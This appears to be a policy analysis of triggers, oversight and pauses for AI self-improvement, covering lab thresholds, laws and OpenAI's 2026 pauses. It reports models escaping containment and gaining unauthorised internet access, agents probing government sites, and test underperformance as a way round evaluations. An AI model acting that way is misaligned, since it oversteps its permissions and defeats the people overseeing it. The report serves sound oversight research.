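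The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that point OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

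The speed test for "Critical" would give late warning. If confirming it took three months, AI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace in that time. Testing for a superhuman research scientist could give earlier warning, but research judgement is harder to score than coding.

### Signs of automation inside a company

Automation's effects on a company's staff, spending and decisions may be visible before any change in the pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some track how much of the work AI does, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

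They suggest that governments start by collecting four of these in confidence: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, how companies divide their compute among activities, and what share of research spending goes to compute. A rising compute share may mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share can also rise with no change in automation. For example, a company that spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff has a compute share of 90 percent. If it doubles its compute spending just to train bigger models, the share rises to about 95 percent.

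Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the indicators together. Heavier use of AI in important decisions deserves some attention, but it becomes much more worrying if the share of AI-written work with defects is also rising.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on three similar quantities: the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Without such evaluators, a company could lower its automation figure by reclassifying a project as "human-led", and no outsider would know.

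These indicators can justify closer monitoring now, but they would make poor triggers for a pause. Nobody knows what level of automation is dangerous, and a company that automates its research carefully may be safer than one that automates half as much and checks nothing.

### Human approval before each generation

Governments could require a person to approve each new generation of AI before it helps build the next, so they wouldn't have to choose a danger level. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes three controls that such a rule would need: human approval for sensitive actions, an isolated environment that limits what a system can change, and logs that nobody can alter. The reviewer should have the power to refuse and shouldn't report to the team that wants to go ahead.

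The hard part is defining a generation. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true RSI. Requiring approval before every large pretraining run is a simple rule to define, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Requiring approval for every code change would overwhelm reviewers. A company could also split one large advance into twenty small updates, each too minor to need approval.

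Counting the total gain since the last approval would prevent that. Suppose a company needs approval whenever a model scores at least five points above the last approved one. Anthropic's September model scored six points more than its August model, so it would have needed approval. The November model scored 4.5 points more than September's, so it would not have needed approval, but a further gain of half a point would have triggered a review.

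Approval would mainly slow the work between finishing one model and using it to develop the next. Experiments could continue in the meantime with the older model. Kaplan supports a related idea of Amodei's, a cooling-off period of some days before a new internal model may work on AI capabilities. A ten-day wait would slow a company by only about 5 percent if each generation takes six months, but by 25 percent if it takes 30 days and by two-thirds if it takes five days. Work by the older model during the wait would reduce these figures. The rule would therefore slow companies little today but a lot in a rapid takeoff, without anyone having to detect the takeoff first.

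A delay is useful only if reviewers find what is wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled test and measuring how often the company's oversight catches it. If reviewers catch 90 percent of attempts, they have only a 12 percent chance of catching twenty independent attempts in a row.

### What the law already reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades internal oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Stanford Law School points out that experiments with RSI count as internal use, so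 the law covers them before any release.

The law doesn't limit the pace of development or require state approval for training runs. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own published framework, which gives company thresholds some legal force.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A guide for laboratory staff by Kodama, Chen and Xu, listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), also covers Illinois's SB 315, another measure aimed at frontier developers.

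The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it might not cover a model used only inside a laboratory to build its successors.

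Kaplan's disclosure shows a similar gap in the American laws. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but duties that apply to individual models may not cover its smaller ones, even if those do most of its research.

### Matching triggers to risks

No single measure covers every risk. The measures that give the earliest warning are the least informative about what a model can do, and the most informative ones require inspectors inside the company.

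| Trigger or rule | When it gives warning | Main way round it | Who could check it | Risk it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Before training | More efficient algorithms | Data-centre inspectors | Very large models from unknown developers |
| Total research compute | Before and during research | Labelling research as customer service | Inspectors with company records | A general race in AI research |
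| Perplexity | After pretraining | Worsening the score; more reinforcement learning | Auditors with the model, code and data | Abilities nobody has tested for |
| Capability index | After all training, before use | Underperforming on tests | Embedded evaluators | A model too capable for existing safeguards |
| Capability gain per month | After several models | Hiding internal models | Embedded evaluators | Progress that outruns institutions |
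| Generation time | As the loop gets shorter | Redefining a generation | Auditors with project records | Runaway self-improvement |
| Automation and oversight indicators | Early, but ambiguously | Reclassifying work as human-led | Embedded evaluators; governments in confidence | People losing track of AI research |
| Approval or a cooling-off period | No warning needed | Splitting up advances; careless review | Auditors with unalterable logs | Flaws that pass to successors |

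## Keeping a control in force

Choosing a trigger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached one of its own thresholds. OpenAI twice stopped part of its research, then decided for itself when to resume. Controls written in advance can fail in several ways, most of which leave signs that outsiders can look for.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

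Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, might cause one by automating research and development in some field, and concluded that the risk was very low. In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

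The report cited a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A small sample can hide a lot of disagreement. If none of 20 respondents says yes, up to 14 percent of their colleagues might still do so, at the 95 percent confidence level. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully.

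METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

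Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but the same reasoning might have led it to clear a more dangerous model. A company needs to fix its method when a reviewer accepts its conclusion for reasons the company didn't give.

### A threshold at 1.97

Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating, because models scored too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests to be distinguished from one another. Anthropic also said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which would have crossed its early-warning threshold.

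METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Brinsa describes the reasoning on each side. In the private version of the Risk Report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

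Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, so the dispute is about how a warning should account for uncertainty. If this estimate was as uncertain as METR's later one, there was about a 46 percent chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance. Even so, an early warning that isn't triggered at such odds gives little advance notice.

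The result also depends on the baseline. According to Cotra, the threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If progress now runs at 29 index points a year, it has sped up 1.9-fold from a baseline of 15 points a year, but only 1.6-fold from a baseline of 18. A company that chooses the baseline after seeing the data can therefore influence whether it crosses the threshold.

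In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic's admission that confidently ruling out such crossings "is becoming increasingly difficult". If a company keeps describing a threshold as nearly or plausibly crossed and nothing changes, the threshold has stopped working as a trigger. A rule could prevent this by applying the control unless the company can show it is below the threshold.

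METR's review also appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Brinsa points out that a model can help build its successor during such a delay. If the successor is already at work when the review appears, the review can still correct the record, but it is too late to control the model it assessed.

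### What redacted evidence can support

When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic could remove non-public evidence from the assessment, but METR kept control of its own methods and conclusions. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders can therefore treat the published conclusion as METR's real opinion. But they can't infer which way the missing evidence points, because Anthropic would want to hide an effective training method whatever it implied about risk. They also can't check whether METR misread any evidence that Anthropic removed, such as a chart. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

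Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That concern is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. However, the most important redactions covered METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the speed-up, because whether the control applies depends partly on that cause.

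A right to veto a whole review is more troubling than a right to redact it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had both rights over their work. Anthropic used neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during its review. But if half of all reviews were unfavourable and companies vetoed half of those, only a third of the published reviews would be unfavourable, and readers would have no way to know that any were missing. Companies could prevent this by announcing each review before it starts, so that people would notice if one never appeared.

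Governments could also read material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check the reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals. OpenAI began its own programme in November with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

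### When a company rewrites its own rule

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If every company promised only to match the others, they could lower their standards together without breaking that promise.

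There are also good reasons to revise rules. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, and METR's complaint in May about partial automation shows why a company might need one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical.

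The timing of a change to a threshold can help show whether a company is fixing the threshold or weakening it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to change a threshold once they have crossed it without harm, and argues that they should honour it anyway. One harmless crossing proves little if serious flaws are rare. A company that changes a threshold as its models approach it could ease suspicion by testing the next model against the old and new versions and publishing both results.

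### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed its work, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many research jobs involving Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

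OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code, put more barriers between research jobs and the internet, and extend its monitoring. Under the new procedure, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false.

OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, five days after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept working normally.

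The incident also exposed a fault in the controls. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. Companies can look for such faults in advance by ordering unannounced stops and timing them.

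OpenAI said it would resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems try to defeat the safeguards. It added blocks at two layers of its defences, abandoned the training run involved, and planned a new one with more alignment work. On September 28, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

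By November, OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the decision to stop the run manually, so a faster response to orders would not by itself have fixed the problem. The automatic stop matters more, provided it works this time, because it doesn't depend on that decision.

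OpenAI said the August changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The pauses also gave rivals time to advance. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year, a competitor would gain about one point during a two-week pause. If AI research ran ten times as fast, the competitor would gain about 11 points in the same period, making it much harder for a developer to pause alone.

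A company that is short of computing power may lose less by pausing. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, while OpenAI was considering a slowdown, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity. This doesn't show that the pauses were insincere, but anyone judging a pause should ask what the company did with the chips it freed.

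OpenAI alone decided when each pause would end. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders can't test a company's confidence, so a better condition would be that the safeguards pass specified tests run by someone outside OpenAI.

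Anthropic held in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August, it found three incidents in which models escaped their test environments. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

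### From the 2023 letter to a joint pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused in response, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched xAI that July.

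The letter did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or who would inspect the laboratories. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 were far shorter and narrower, but OpenAI could order them on its own and had specific faults to fix.

In June 2026 Anthropic set out what a joint pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in multiple countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to state what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. If this system existed and the other leading developers verifiably slowed down or paused, Anthropic expects it would do the same.

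| | Who stops | What ends the pause | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | All laboratories training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Not specified |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Leading laboratories in several countries | A condition agreed in advance | The laboratories, with an adjudicator for disputes |

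The dispute over 1.97 shows why Anthropic's list includes an adjudicator. Suppose several companies agree to pause when AI doubles the pace of progress. One company estimates its own speed-up at 1.9, but a rival estimates it at 2.1. Unless someone has the power to decide which estimate counts, the first company will carry on and the rival will have a reason to do the same.

Agreement also faces legal and political obstacles. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Laboratories that want to jointly limit their work may need a government's permission first. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

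### Why training is easier to hide than a missile

Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance, which is a higher standard. Inspectors can detect a violation by finding one secret training run, but to verify a pause they need good reason to believe that no such run exists anywhere.

A missile silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, and satellites can photograph it. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers.

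Even inspectors with good records could miss a large training run. In the previous section's example, 25,000 chips needed nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations. If a company had a million chips, that run would use 2.5 percent of its computing power, so inspectors who could account for 95 percent might miss it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the company could train an equally capable model two years later with fewer than 3,000 chips, or about 0.3 percent of the total.

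Faster research also lets a cheater gain more before anyone notices. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a secret project in any given month, which gives them a 47 percent chance of finding it within six months. If AI made research ten times as fast, the project would make six months' progress in 18 days, and inspectors would have only about a 6 percent chance of finding it in that time. Inspections that deter cheating today could therefore fail to deter it in a rapid takeoff.

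Some evidence of secret training might appear only after the pause. If a company's first new model were much better than its last one before the pause, the company might have kept training during it. This test would work poorly if the agreement allowed research on algorithms, because that research could produce the same jump.

### What the missile treaty shows

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, agreeing to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side had inspected the other's sites.

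The treaty shows that governments that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections. It also dealt with a problem like that of chips with several uses. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept making a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one, so American inspectors monitored the factory gate for years and could X-ray what came out.

But gate inspections work because missiles are large objects that have to leave the factory. A finished AI model is a file, and a laboratory can use it to build a successor without moving it out of the building. The treaty also banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single banned missile was enough to prove a violation. Inspectors would have no such simple test under a pause that still lets companies serve customers.

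The treaty is a less useful model for handling disputes. It set up a commission where the parties could discuss complaints, but gave no one the power to rule on them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, of breaking the treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A six-month AI pause would expire long before a five-year dispute over compliance ended.

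Negotiations for the treaty began in 1981 and took six years, even though the two countries already had experience of arms control. Anthropic says such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long. So the treaty is better evidence that verification is possible than that anyone could set it up after a takeoff had begun.

### Who gains from a pause?

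Some critics think Anthropic's proposal serves its own interests. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, previously accused the company of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the proposal is genuine and sees "zero chance" of a slowdown. The magazine asked Anthropic how a slowdown would work and received no answer.

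The proposal would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors, and Anthropic would lose revenue and research time in a real pause. But slowing everyone down would also help Anthropic stay near the front. While the proposal's conditions can't yet be met, Anthropic gives up little by making it and can continue at full speed.

A company can propose a useful verification system for selfish reasons, but its motives still affect how much others should rely on its promise to stop. Anthropic's decision to open its records to METR is some evidence of good faith, because the result was less favourable than what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence by naming an acceptable trigger and adjudicator now, before it knows which company will be ahead when the trigger is reached.
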